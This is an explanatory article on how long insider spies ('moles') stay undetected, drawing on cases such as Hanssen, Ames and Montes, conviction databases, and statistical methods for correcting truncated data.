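# How Long Moles Go Undetected, and Why

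## What a mole is and how time to discovery is counted

A mole is a member of an organization who secretly works for an outside power while keeping the organization's trust. The organization is usually an intelligence service, a foreign ministry or an armed force, and the outside power is usually another state. A mole already has a pass, a security clearance and colleagues who expect to see him, so he doesn't have to get past the guards as an ordinary spy would. Some moles last only weeks, while others last for most of a career. Victor Manuel Rocha, a former American ambassador to Bolivia, admitted in 2024 that he had been an agent of Cuba since 1973.

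A mole's sponsor is the state or service the mole works for, and the handler is the officer who directs the mole on the sponsor's behalf. Counterintelligence is the work of finding and stopping other services' spies, and the word also refers to the units that do it. In the United States, the lead agency is the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). A service that sees signs of a penetration (a mole somewhere inside it) may start a mole hunt, an investigation that begins with the damage and looks for the person responsible.

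Some writers use the word "mole" only for people whom a sponsor recruited early and then steered towards secrets. Rocha fits this narrower sense, since he admitted taking a job at the State Department to further his work for Cuba. Aldrich Ames does not, because he had worked at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) for more than twenty years before he sold any secrets. The broader sense is more useful for studying detection, because in both cases the employer has to find a traitor among people it already trusts.

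Moles begin as volunteers or as recruits. A volunteer approaches the sponsor unasked, as Ames did on 16 April 1985 when he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and left an envelope for the senior officer there from the KGB, the Soviet Union's main intelligence service. A recruit accepts an offer. Ana Montes, who became a leading analyst of Cuba at the Defense Intelligence Agency, was a graduate student when a classmate sounded her out in the summer of 1984. That December, at dinner with a Cuban intelligence officer in New York, she agreed to help. Herbig (2017) studied 209 Americans who had committed espionage or related offences in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*. Of the 207 she could classify, 120 were volunteers and 87 were recruits. Foreign intelligence services had recruited 57 of the 87, and friends or relatives had recruited the rest.

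Whether a mole was recruited or volunteered affects how the mole can be caught. A service knows the name of anyone it recruits, and an officer who defects from that service may reveal it. A volunteer can withhold it. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, refused to tell his handlers who he was. Ames, by contrast, identified himself in his first envelope by including a page from a CIA directory with his name highlighted.

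Moles are discovered in a few ways. A defector, or a source still working inside the sponsor's service, may supply a name or enough detail to lead to one. In August 1985 the KGB officer Vitaly Yurchenko told the CIA about a former employee whom the KGB called "Robert", and the CIA worked out that this was Edward Lee Howard. Codebreakers may read the sponsor's messages. Investigators may draw up access lists of the people who could have known each betrayed secret, and look for a name that recurs. Wives, former wives and colleagues sometimes report what they have seen. An undercover officer may pose as a new handler and let the suspect talk, though the person must usually be under suspicion already. Memoirs and opened archives also reveal old spies. More recently, investigators have been able to use audit trails, which are computer records of who opened, searched for or copied what, but these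 help only if somebody reads them.

### The dates that start and stop the clock

Detection latency is the time from a spy's first betrayal to arrest, confession, flight or public exposure, whichever comes first. The employer's first unexplained loss and the first suspicion of the actual spy fall between those two dates.

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, in *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), established the full sequence of events in Hanssen's case. He first sold secrets in November 1979, to the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. In late 1986 the FBI learned that Moscow had arrested two KGB officers who were the FBI's most important Soviet sources. These appear to be the first losses the FBI noticed that trace back to Hanssen. In August 1990 Hanssen's brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash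 in a dresser drawer, but the supervisor dismissed the matter. The FBI opened an investigation of Hanssen in late 2000 and arrested him on 18 February 2001.

His detection latency is therefore 21 years and three months. It would be about 14 years if measured from the first visible loss, ten and a half years from his brother-in-law's report, and three months from the opening of the investigation. Each measure is valid for some question about the FBI, but two cases are comparable only if both are measured from the same event.

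The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994), found that Ames gave the KGB the identities of more than ten important sources on 13 June 1985. By the end of that year the CIA's Soviet division knew that Howard's treachery alone could not explain its losses. The FBI arrested Ames in February 1994. About eight of his nearly nine years as a spy thus passed after the CIA knew that something was badly wrong, whereas Hanssen spied for seven years before the FBI saw any sign. Earlier warning might have shortened Hanssen's spying, but in Ames's case the CIA had the warning and failed to identify him.

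All of these dates are less certain than they look, because losses are hard to assign to one person. Ames had betrayed the same two KGB officers in June 1985, and Hanssen confirmed the information that October, so the arrests are part of both men's histories. Howard makes it even harder to assign losses, because he had known about some of the operations that Ames also gave away.

Suspicion often begins with a remark that somebody remembers later. In 1996 an employee of the Defense Intelligence Agency expressed concern about Montes, but a security review found too little to pursue. The FBI arrested her five years later. This may have been a missed chance, though security offices presumably also hear such concerns about innocent people.

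Starting dates are the hardest to establish, because they often depend on what the spy admits. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that when Rocha was arrested, he was accused of spying since at least 1981. When he pleaded guilty, according to the Justice Department, he admitted to having started in 1973, which added eight years to his time to discovery. Some spies never talk, and others admit only what investigators can already prove, so the record probably understates how long they spied.

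Even when a spy cooperates, someone has to decide what counts as the first betrayal. Montes agreed to help the Cubans in December 1984 and made her first secret trip to Cuba in March 1985. She did not have wide access to the secrets Cuba wanted until she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency later that year. Herbig's list puts her start at 1980, but the later date is better supported. *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005), by the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General, puts her recruitment in late 1984. The office's staff had interviewed her and read more than 40 transcripts of her debriefings.

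The count usually ends with an arrest, but not always. Howard slipped away from FBI surveillance in September 1985 and settled in the Soviet Union. The British art historian Anthony Blunt confessed privately in 1964, but the public did not learn of it until 1979. His time to discovery is 27 years by the usual rule, which counts to his confession, and 42 years if counted to his public exposure.

### Active period and detection latency

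The active period covers the years in which a spy was passing information. It can be far shorter than the detection latency, because spies stop, and some start again.

Hanssen spied during three periods. The first ran from November 1979 to the spring of 1981, when his wife found him in the basement with a message from the GRU. He volunteered again in October 1985, this time to the KGB, and stopped in December 1991. He approached a GRU officer in 1993 without success, then resumed spying in July 1999 and continued until his arrest. In total, he spied for a little over nine years within a latency of 21 years.

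Robert Lipka is the more extreme example. He was a young soldier working at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking service, and Herbig dates his first betrayal to September 1965. In Spyscape's *Episode 102*, John Whiteside, the FBI agent on the case, described allegations that Lipka passed the KGB more than 200 top-secret documents between 1965 and 1967. Lipka supposedly used about 50 dead drops, hiding places where one side leaves a package for the other to collect. The KGB paid him $27,000. He left the NSA in 1967 to go to college, and the FBI arrested him on 23 February 1996, more than 30 years after he began.

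It is uncertain when Lipka stopped spying. The Los Angeles Times, in *Ex-GI Charged as Soviet Spy in Cold War Era*, reported a charge covering 1965 to the mid-1970s, well after he had left his post. He could have continued that long, since he later offered an undercover FBI contact documents he still had from the NSA. Either way, he had been inactive for about twenty years or more when the FBI arrested him.

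Lipka was caught because other people knew about his spying. A source told the FBI about him. He then admitted his spying during the undercover operation, which ended its contact with him in December 1993, according to DVIDS's *Former Intelligence Analyst Arrested for Espionage (23 FEB 1996)*. The following year, the former KGB officer Oleg Kalugin published a memoir that mentioned an unnamed American soldier whose age, dates and access matched Lipka's. The prosecution also had a witness, reportedly his former wife, who had gone with him to some of the drops, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Long Arm of the Law Nabs Suspected Spy*.

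Lipka was dormant for part of his 30 years undetected. A dormant spy copies nothing, meets nobody and causes no new losses, so the discovery rate, the chance per year that someone finds a spy who is still undetected, is probably lower in the quiet years than in the busy ones. Latency shows how long a betrayal stayed hidden, but the active period is a better measure of how long a person can go on betraying an employer day after day.

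Time in the job also matters, because a mole may be discovered long after leaving. Rocha joined the State Department in 1981 and left in 2002, so he was a mole inside it for 21 years. The FBI arrested him another 21 years later, and no check on serving employees could have found him after he left.

### Thirteen cases

Latency in the table runs from the first recorded betrayal, or from recruitment where no better date exists, and is rounded to the nearest year. An asterisk marks a disputed start date. A dagger marks a row with the dates usually given in histories, which are less reliable than dates from an official inquiry or a court case.

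| Mole | Position and sponsor | Start | End | Latency in years | What exposed the mole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Hanssen | FBI agent; Soviet Union, then Russia | Nov 1979 | Arrest, Feb 2001 | 21 | Information that reached the FBI in 2000 |
| Aldrich Ames | CIA officer; Soviet Union, then Russia | Apr 1985 | Arrest, Feb 1994 | 9 | CIA and FBI review of lost cases |
| Ana Montes | Defense Intelligence Agency analyst; Cuba | Dec 1984* | Arrest, Sept 2001 | 17 | Search for an unidentified Cuban agent |
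| Larry Wu-Tai Chin | CIA translator; China | 1952* | Arrest, Nov 1985 | 33 | A source in Chinese intelligence |
| Victor Manuel Rocha | US diplomat; Cuba | 1973* | Arrest, Dec 2023 | 50 | Admissions to an undercover FBI agent |
| John Walker | US Navy radioman; Soviet Union | Jan 1968* | Arrest, May 1985 | 17 | His former wife |
| Robert Lipka | US soldier at the NSA; Soviet Union | Sept 1965 | Arrest, Feb 1996 | 30 | A source, then an undercover operation |
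| Kim Philby† | British intelligence officer; Soviet Union | 1934 | Flight, 1963 | 29 | An old friend's account |
| Donald Maclean† | British diplomat; Soviet Union | 1934 | Flight, 1951 | 17 | Decrypted Soviet cables |
| Anthony Blunt† | Wartime officer of MI5, the British security service; Soviet Union | 1937 | Confession, 1964 | 27 | An American he had recruited |
| Heinz Felfe† | West German intelligence officer; Soviet Union | 1951 | Arrest, 1961 | 10 | A Polish defector |
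| Günter Guillaume† | Aide to the West German chancellor; East Germany | 1956 | Arrest, 1974 | 18 | Decrypted radio messages |
| Dmitri Polyakov† | GRU officer; United States | 1961 | Arrest, 1986 | 25 | Betrayal by Hanssen and Ames |

The dates for Chin and Walker come from Herbig's list, while the explanations of what exposed them are those usually given in histories. Some accounts say Chin began working for China in the 1940s. Walker's dates give a latency of a little over 17 years, although Eric Lang gives 20 in his preface to Herbig's study. The 1956 date for Guillaume is the year he moved to West Germany as an East German agent, long before he had access to a chancellor's papers.

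These are famous cases, and they are famous partly because they lasted. Only 56 of Herbig's 209 Americans spied for five years or more.

### Where the evidence comes from

Nobody has a complete record of moles, so researchers have to combine several partial ones. Databases such as Herbig's allow comparisons across many people, but she built hers mainly from press reports, books and other open sources, and she expects that further cases remain secret or undiscovered. Statisticians can try to correct for the missing spies, but they have to make assumptions about people nobody has observed. Official inquiries examine single cases in much more detail, though the public may see little of it. The Justice Department's investigators gathered more than 368,000 pages on Hanssen and questioned him at length, yet the public received a 31-page summary of a 674-page report. The Defense Department released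 its review of the Montes case but blacked out much of the account of how she was identified. One of its counterintelligence officials told the reviewers, "We only really catch the dumb spies." A sponsor's archives can reveal agents whom the other side never caught, though few intelligence services open their files. Historians can use personnel and case files to reconstruct what colleagues knew at the time, and the records of mole hunts include the false trails and innocent suspects that a history of convicted spies leaves out. Computer logs record behaviour as it happens and do not depend on a confession, but they go back only a few decades and miss whatever a mole remembers, overhears or carries out on paper.

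## What databases of convicted spies show

The most detailed public list of American spies comes from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which the US Defense Department founded in 1986 in response to John Walker's spy ring. PERSEREC has added to its database ever since, and its researchers have published four studies of it. *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (Wood and Wiskoff, 1992) covered 117 people. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) covered 150, *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) covered 173, and the 2017 study covered 209.

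Some of the 36 spies added since 2008 had begun decades earlier but came to light late, so the number of Americans known to have started spying in the 1970s or 1980s is still rising.

### Who is on the list

Herbig counts only American citizens. She includes people convicted of espionage or a closely related crime, even if their attempt failed. She also includes people who escaped an espionage conviction by defecting, dying, receiving immunity or pleading guilty to a lesser crime, if the evidence against them is clear. Including the plea bargains matters because prosecutors often accept a lesser plea to keep secrets out of open court.

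Many of the 209 were not moles. Marc Knapp was trying to export a fighter jet to Iran when federal agents arrested him in 2010. In 1985 Randy Jeffries, a messenger for a stenography company, took home classified testimony he was supposed to destroy and offered it to the Soviets. The FBI arrested him within a week. Edward Buchanan, an Air Force trainee, offered to sell secrets he did not yet have.

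The mix of offences has also changed. Almost everyone who started offending during the Cold War passed national defence secrets to a foreign government, which Herbig calls classic espionage. Among those who started in 1990 or later, 78 percent did. The rest leaked to the press, worked as unregistered foreign agents, broke export laws or stole trade secrets. In this later group as a whole, 44 percent held no current security clearance.

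### How long they spied

Herbig sorts people by the year they began spying, and then by how long they continued. The last row of the table leaves out anyone the authorities stopped before any information was passed.

| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Stopped before passing anything | 6 | 29 | 19 |
| Spied for less than 1 year | 14 | 10 | 14 |
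| Spied for 1 to 4.9 years | 23 | 16 | 22 |
| Spied for 5 years or more | 25 | 19 | 12 |
| 5 years or more, as a share of everyone | 37% | 26% | 18% |
| 5 years or more, as a share of those who passed something | 40% | 42% | 25% |

The first half of the fall from 37 to 26 to 18 percent, which Herbig calls "heartening" for counterespionage, comes entirely from people who never managed to spy. In the 1980s a wave of young enlisted servicemen tried to sell secrets for quick money, and most of them failed. They made the average spying career look shorter, but among people who did pass information, those who began in the 1980s were as likely to last five years as those who began earlier.

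The drop after 1990 is more substantial. If the share had stayed at 42 percent, about 20 of the 48 people who passed something would have lasted five years, but only 12 did. Part of this drop is also an illusion, caused by what statisticians call right truncation. Someone who started in 2012 could not have spied for five years by 2015, and anyone still undetected in 2015 is missing from the data.

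### From the first act to the arrest

An appendix to the same study gives a starting date and an arrest date for each person, from which it is possible to work out detection latencies. A hand count gives this distribution:

| Time from first act to arrest | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 84 | 40% |
| 1 to 5 years | 59 | 28% |
| 5 to 10 years | 30 | 14% |
| 10 to 20 years | 18 | 9% |
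| 20 years or more | 18 | 9% |

Here 66 people reach five years, compared with 56 in the table of spying careers, mainly because some people, such as Lipka, stopped spying long before they were caught.

The median latency is about two years, meaning that half of the 209 lasted less than that. The mean is about five years because a few very long cases raise it much more than they raise the median. Larry Chin's 33 years, for example, add as much to the total as 33 people who each lasted a year.

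For an American who has just made a first approach to a foreign power, two years is a fair guess at the time until arrest, and arrest within months is quite likely. That guess includes people who tried to phone an embassy but reached the FBI. Leaving out the 54 who never passed anything raises the median to about three and a half years. A serious mole, who has a job with access to secrets and a working arrangement with a handler, will probably last longer. Of the 66 people who lasted five years, 36 lasted ten, and half of those lasted twenty.

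The long cases matter even more to an employer. The 209 spies went undetected for a combined total of roughly 1,100 years, and the 36 who lasted a decade or more account for nearly two-thirds of that time. On a random day in those decades, most of the people on the list who had begun spying on American institutions but had not yet been caught would have been among those 36, even though they make up only a sixth of the list.

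The same counts give a rough discovery rate. The authorities caught about 40 percent of the people on the list within a year. After that they caught about 15 percent of the remainder each year up to the fifth year, 11 percent a year between the fifth and the tenth, and 7 percent a year between the tenth and the twentieth. The rate may fall because spies become safer with practice or go quiet. It may also fall because the careless ones are caught early and the careful ones remain, even if no individual spy's risk changes. The dates alone cannot separate these explanations. The true rates must be lower, because the list includes only spies who were eventually caught.

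### Mistakes in the dates

Some of the dates are wrong. Herbig's start date for Montes is too early, and correcting it would cut her latency from 21 years to 17 and take her out of the twenty-year group. Donald King, a Navy man who began spying in October 1989, is listed as arrested in the thirtieth month of 1980. Benjamin Bishop's start date is listed as the fifteenth month of 2012. Both dates are obvious typing errors, and both cases were probably short.

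Other errors are harder to spot. The list dates Marta Velazquez's arrest to June 2002, although Herbig's own text names her as someone who came to light only after 2008. It dates the start of spying by Hassan Abujihaad, a sailor, to July 2001, but the secret he was accused of passing was a plan for ships to sail that spring, so he must have started earlier.

Taylor and Snow (1997), in *Cold War Spies*, collected public information on 139 Americans whom the government had charged with spying, and gave start and end dates for most of them. Many of the same people appear in the other study, but the two lists differ considerably, even though both were carefully compiled.

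| Spy | Taylor and Snow | Herbig |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Kim, Navy intelligence | 1979 to October 1996 (17 years) | April to September 1996 (5 months) |
| Jonathan Pollard, Navy intelligence | 1976 to November 1985 (9 years) | June 1984 to November 1985 (17 months) |
| Steven Lalas, State Department | 1991 to 1993 (2 years) | 1977 to May 1993 (16 years) |
| Joseph Helmich, Army | To July 1964 (2 years) | 1963 to July 1981 (18 years) |
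| Robert Lipka, Army, at the NSA | 1965 to 1974 (9 years) | September 1965 to February 1996 (30 years) |

The two studies differ on Helmich and Lipka only because Taylor and Snow counted to the end of the spying, while Herbig's list counts to the arrest. For Kim, Pollard and Lalas, they disagree about when the spying began, by as much as 17 years. Herbig's dates are probably better, since she had twenty more years of published material to work from. Kim had been accused but not yet convicted when Taylor and Snow's article went to press. Taylor and Snow also misdate the start of Ames's spying, giving about 1984 in their appendix and 1991 in their text. He began in April 1985.

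Errors like these should not move the median much, because so many people on the list lasted only a short time. They matter more for claims about the longest-lasting spies, since there are only 18 of them and a single wrong date can add or remove one.

Legal definitions also keep some important moles off the lists. William Weisband spied inside the NSA, but the government charged him only with failing to report to a grand jury, so Taylor and Snow left him out. He is not among Herbig's 209 either.

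### How they were caught

Taylor and Snow found that many spies were very careless. Since 1976, at least 16 of the people in their database had telephoned or walked into the Soviet embassy to offer secrets. The FBI was listening, sent its own people to meet them, bought what they had and arrested them. One would-be spy threw a packet of classified papers over the embassy wall with a note asking for money. The Soviets thought it was a bomb and called the fire department. Another, Robert Haguewood, explained his plans to an off-duty policeman sitting next to him at a bar.

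Spies also became more likely to be caught on their first attempt. Leaving aside defectors who got away, 23 percent of the spies caught between 1945 and 1977 were caught the first time they tried, and 38 percent from 1978 onwards. Taylor and Snow credit much of this change to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which created a special court to approve wiretaps in secret. Before the act, presidents or attorneys general approved such taps themselves. Judges sometimes threw out the resulting evidence, and the FBI became reluctant to use it. Attorneys general approved an average of 177 national security taps a year between 1965 and 1974, while the new court approved an average of 530 a year between 1980 and 1994.

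The timing fits, but the act's effect is hard to separate from that of the clumsy volunteers of the 1980s, who would have pushed up the share of first-time failures under any law. A tap on an embassy telephone catches people who call the embassy but does little against a spy who is already in place and never calls. The act probably helped more in such cases once investigators had a name. Even then, the FBI needed almost a year after identifying Ames as a spy in March 1993 to gather the evidence for a trial. Taylor and Snow acknowledge that nobody can measure the law's exact contribution while so much about the cases remains classified.

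They also suspected that a highly skilled spy would be very hard to catch. They cannot test this with their data, because such a spy might never have been included in it.

### Americans arrested since 2015

Several of the longest-running American spies were exposed after the period covered by PERSEREC's data. The table lists four of them and the group each would belong to in Herbig's study. The dates, except Rocha's, are the ones usually given in accounts of the court cases.

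| Spy | Position and sponsor | Start | Arrest | Latency in years | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victor Manuel Rocha | US diplomat; Cuba | 1973 | December 2023 | 50 | 1947–1979 |
| Peter Debbins | Army Special Forces officer; Russia | December 1996 | August 2020 | 24 | 1990 onwards |
| Alexander Yuk Ching Ma | Former CIA officer, later an FBI linguist; China | March 2001 | August 2020 | 19 | 1990 onwards |
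| Jerry Chun Shing Lee | Former CIA officer; China | April 2010 | January 2018 | 8 | 1990 onwards |

Of the 67 people in Herbig's study who began spying in 1990 or later, none had a latency of twenty years and only three had reached ten. But Debbins and Ma had started well before 2015 and were still uncaught in 2017, so these figures were not good evidence that very long penetrations had ended with the Cold War. Debbins's case is weaker evidence about active spying, since he reportedly stopped in 2011.

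These four do not show that spies now typically go undetected for longer. The FBI has caught others quickly since 2015. For example, it arrested Jonathan Toebbe, a Navy nuclear engineer, in 2021, about 18 months after he mailed his first offer to a foreign government.

### European convictions

Most of the European figures come from the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI). Its *Threat of spies is increasing in Europe* (2022) describes a study of 62 people in publicly known cases of infiltration or insider spying between 2010 and 2021. Courts convicted 42 of them. Michael Jonsson, who led the work, called this "the tip of an iceberg". According to PISM, a Polish research institute, nearly two-thirds of the cases in FOI's data took place in Poland and the Baltic states.

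*Espionage by Europeans* (Jonsson, 2024) compared European convictions from the same years with the American studies. In both places the spies were overwhelmingly male and middle-aged, and most worked outside defence and intelligence agencies. European conviction data therefore have the same weakness as PERSEREC's for studying moles.

Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe* describes a larger Swedish study from 2026, which covers 70 people convicted in 20 countries between 2008 and 2024. Their average age was 48, and 47 of them had links to Russia. China came next, with six cases. Breached.Company's summary of the study lists 19 convictions in Estonia and eight in Germany, which has about sixty times as many people. Estonia probably has more convictions because it looks harder for spies and is readier to put them on trial, rather than because it has more of them. Other countries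 may avoid prosecutions that would reveal further secrets.

The 2026 study also found that foreign services increasingly hire people for one small task, such as photographing a port or a weapons shipment, although long-term infiltration continues. Elina Elveborg Lindskog, who led the study, said the sponsor does not care whether these people get caught, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Espionage in Europe becomes more complex*. Traditional insiders, who have a clearance and access to secrets, still make up nearly half of the cases. If people hired for single tasks become a larger share of convictions, the median time to discovery will fall even if insiders go undetected for as long as before, much as the failed volunteers of the 1980s distorted the American figures.

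Insiders in Europe can still go undetected for a long time. Sweden convicted two men of spying for the GRU over nearly ten years. One of them worked for the Security Service and the armed forces during that period. The investigation had been running since 2017, according to the Swedish Prosecution Authority's *Comment from the prosecutors on verdict concerning gross espionage*, but the men were in custody only from the autumn of 2021. Even Estonia, which has convicted many spies, can be slow to find one. *Europe is split over how to thwart Putin's spies* (Fitzwilliam, 2024) reports that Viacheslav Morozov, a Russian professor of political theory at the country's most prestigious university, had been working for Moscow for 14 years.

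## Estimating the spies who were never caught

A list of caught spies leaves out two groups. Investigators caught some spies only after the researchers closed the list. Others are never identified, because they die without revealing their secret or because the sponsor destroys the file. Statisticians have a good way to account for the first group. Estimating the second requires evidence from outside the list, most of which comes from the sponsors' archives and messages.

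### Spies the data closed too soon to include

Suppose that 100 moles start work, four a year for 25 years, and that counterintelligence finds them at a constant discovery rate of 0.1 a year. Their true average latency is 1 divided by 0.1, or ten years. A researcher who collects every known case at the end of the 25 years will find 63 moles, with an average latency of about five and a half years, and miss the 37 who are still undetected.

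This is right truncation, which also distorts the figures for Americans who began spying after 1990. A mole who started in year 24 can appear on the list only if someone catches him within a year, so most of the cases missing from the list are long ones. In the example, 37 percent of moles will eventually last ten years or more, but only 17 percent of those on the list did.

Right truncation can also create a false trend. The average latency is 6.9 years among caught moles who began 20 years before the data closed, but 2.3 years among those who began five years before. Someone comparing the two groups might conclude that counterintelligence had become three times as fast, although the discovery rate never changed. According to *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, the distortion is largest while an epidemic is growing, because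 so many infections are recent. A sponsor that recruited more moles every year would produce the same effect.

### The correction from AIDS research

Epidemiologists faced this problem in the 1980s, when they wanted to know how long HIV takes to cause AIDS. Doctors could date infections from blood transfusions, but nobody knew how many people the transfusions had infected, and patients entered the data only once they developed AIDS. *Nonparametric Analysis of Truncated Survival-Data, with Application to AIDS* (Lagakos, Barraj and DeGruttola, 1988) solved the problem by analyzing the data in reverse time.

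The ordinary way to study a delay is to take everyone who has lasted x years and ask how many reach the end in the following year. For spies this is impossible, since most of the people who have lasted x years are invisible. The backward question is how many of the spies with a latency of x years or less had a latency of exactly x. That needs only spies who are already on the list. The answers multiply together to give the whole distribution:

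P(latency at most x) = the product, over every observed latency x_j longer than x, of (1 − d_j/n_j)

Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021) define both counts in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*. Applied to spies, d_j is the number on the list whose latency was exactly x_j, and n_j is the number on the list whose latency was x_j or less and who began at least x_j years before the data closed. The starting-date condition excludes anyone who began too late to show a latency of x_j.

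Take five caught spies:

| Spy | Years from first betrayal to the close of the data | Latency in years |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 12 |
| B | 15 | 3 |
| C | 10 | 7 |
| D | 8 | 2 |
| E | 4 | 1 |

The calculation starts from the longest latency, A's 12 years. Only A and B began at least 12 years before the close, so n is 2. Only A lasted exactly 12 years, so d is 1 and the factor is 1 − 1/2. At seven years, n is 3, counting B, C and D. A is excluded because his latency was longer than seven years, and E because he began less than seven years before the close. The remaining steps work the same way.

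| x_j | Spies counted in n_j | d_j/n_j | Factor | Estimated chance of a latency below x_j | Uncorrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | A, B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4/5 |
| 7 | B, C, D | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 3/5 |
| 3 | B, D, E | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/9 | 2/5 |
| 2 | D, E | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/9 | 1/5 |
| 1 | E | 1/1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average latency rises from 5 years to 7.8. This estimate is very rough with so few spies, because the first factor halves everything below it and depends on comparing just two people. Seaman and colleagues advise stopping at a shorter latency when few cases could have reached the longest one.

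The method assumes that how long a spy goes undetected does not depend on when the spying began. That is doubtful over long periods, because wiretap law, vetting and computer records have all changed.

The formula also cannot estimate beyond the longest latency that the data could have shown, which is 20 years for these five spies, and it treats everyone as caught by then. Seaman and colleagues show that the data would look the same whether every case ended within the limit or only one in a thousand did. The transfusion data have the same kind of limit. In the version used in the *coxrt vignette*, a guide to statistical software for this problem, the earliest infection was only three and a half years before the data closed. Untreated HIV usually takes about ten years to cause AIDS, so most of the true incubation periods could not have appeared in the data.

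A researcher can fit a smooth curve to the short latencies and extend it, but nothing in the data tests the extended part. Seaman and colleagues give the example of COVID-19 patients whom ventilators keep alive for a long time, which a curve fitted to the early deaths would not account for. Moles could easily split in a similar way, with a large group that is caught early and a small group that is very hard to find.

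### Americans who began spying after 1990

This applies to the 67 people in Herbig's study who began in 1990 or later. The data closed in 2015, so only those who began before 2006 could have reached a latency of ten years, and three did. Applying the correction to the individual dates would raise the estimated share of long cases, but it would not show how many people were still at large.

Three cases can settle little about how many spies were never caught, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the cohort mixes careless spies, whom the FBI catches almost at once, with careful moles who began at an even pace over the 25 years. The three long cases must then come from the careful group, but estimating that group's size requires assuming a discovery rate.

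| Assumed discovery rate for careful moles | Careful moles needed to produce three ten-year cases | Of these, still at large in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 a year | 28 | 10 |
| 0.05 a year | 28 | 16 |
| 0.02 a year | 45 | 35 |
| 0.01 a year | 77 | 68 |

All four rows fit the three cases equally well. The true number at large was at least three, because the FBI has since caught Lee, Ma and Debbins, but an upper limit is much harder to defend.

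### Discovery rates for one spy and for several

If the discovery rate h is constant, the chance that a spy is still undetected after t years is e^(−ht), where e is about 2.718. At a rate of 0.1 a year, the chance is 61 percent after five years, 37 percent after ten and 14 percent after twenty. Because the rate is constant, a mole who has lasted 15 years is as likely to be caught in the next year as one who began yesterday.

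Real discovery rates differ from spy to spy. A mole is easier to catch if he telephones an embassy than if he never meets his handler in his own country, and his risk rises if an officer of the service he works for is about to go over to the other side. This variation alone could produce the falling discovery rates in Herbig's list. Suppose half of a group face a rate of 0.5 a year and half face 0.05. The group's average rate starts at 0.275, drops to 0.09 after five years and reaches 0.055 after ten, because nearly all the high-risk spies have been caught by then. If Herbig's rates fall for the same reason, the spies missing from her list were probably harder to find than those on it.

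Some spies also become impossible to discover because they die or the evidence is lost. Suppose this happens to a mole at a rate of 0.025 a year, while investigators find him at a rate of 0.05 a year. The chance that he is ever found is 0.05 divided by 0.075, or two-thirds. The spies who are found will have an average latency of about 13 years, compared with 20 years if every spy remained discoverable. Collecting data for longer does not correct this underestimate.

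A sponsor may have several moles in one institution. If there are n moles, each with the same discovery rate h, and their discoveries are independent, the chance that all remain undetected after t years is exp(−nht). At a rate of 0.1 a year, a single mole has a 61 percent chance of lasting five years. The chance that all of them last that long is 22 percent for three moles and less than 1 percent for ten. With ten moles, the first is caught after one year on average.

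Independence is a strong assumption, though good tradecraft can make it closer to true. *Die HV A und ihre Militärspionage* (Müller-Enbergs, 2021) describes how the HV A, East Germany's foreign intelligence service, could have two sources in the same West German institution under different sections, without either section head knowing about the other's source. But the HV A also kept a central card index, and anyone who obtained it could find both sources.

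Moles in one institution also share its security office, so how good that office is affects the risk to all of them. Suppose the annual detection rate for all ten moles is either 0.18 or 0.02, with even odds. The average is still 0.1, but the chance that all ten go undetected for five years rises from under 1 percent to 18 percent. An employer that has found no moles for years may therefore have none, or it may be bad at finding them.

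### Grimes's model of conspiracies

The best-known calculation of this kind, in Grimes's *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), concerns conspiracies. It assumes that any leak exposes the whole secret and that each participant has the same small chance p of leaking in a year. With N participants, the yearly rate of exposure is r = 1 − (1 − p)^N, and the chance that the secret has come out after t years is 1 − exp(−rt). When p × N is small, r is almost exactly N × p, so this is the formula for several spies with p in place of h.

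Grimes estimated p from three exposed secrets:

| Secret | People Grimes counted | Years to exposure | Estimated p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The NSA's PRISM surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0000041 |
| The Tuskegee study, which left Black men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0000042 |
| Faulty forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 |

He then applied the lowest value to popular conspiracy theories. A faked moon landing known to all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 would have had a 95 percent chance of exposure within 3.7 years. A conspiracy could have no more than 125 members if its chance of exposure over a century was to stay under 5 percent.

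The first version wrongly used a formula for a fixed rate in cases where the number of conspirators changed. As conspirators died, the calculated chance that the secret had already come out went down, which is impossible. A reader, nmrqip (2016), pointed out the error three days after publication in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) replaced the formula with one that adds up the changing rate year by year. The results for groups of constant size did not change, and he used the corrected version again in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*.

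The more serious problem is the choice of cases. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes took his leak rate from secrets that had come out, while nobody knows how many have not. The three cases also have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers published their work in medical journals, whereas Edward Snowden took great personal risks to reveal PRISM. The philosopher M Dentith also objected that none of the three whistleblowers was a conspirator. Hagen thinks this goes a little too far, because all three worked inside the institutions concerned.

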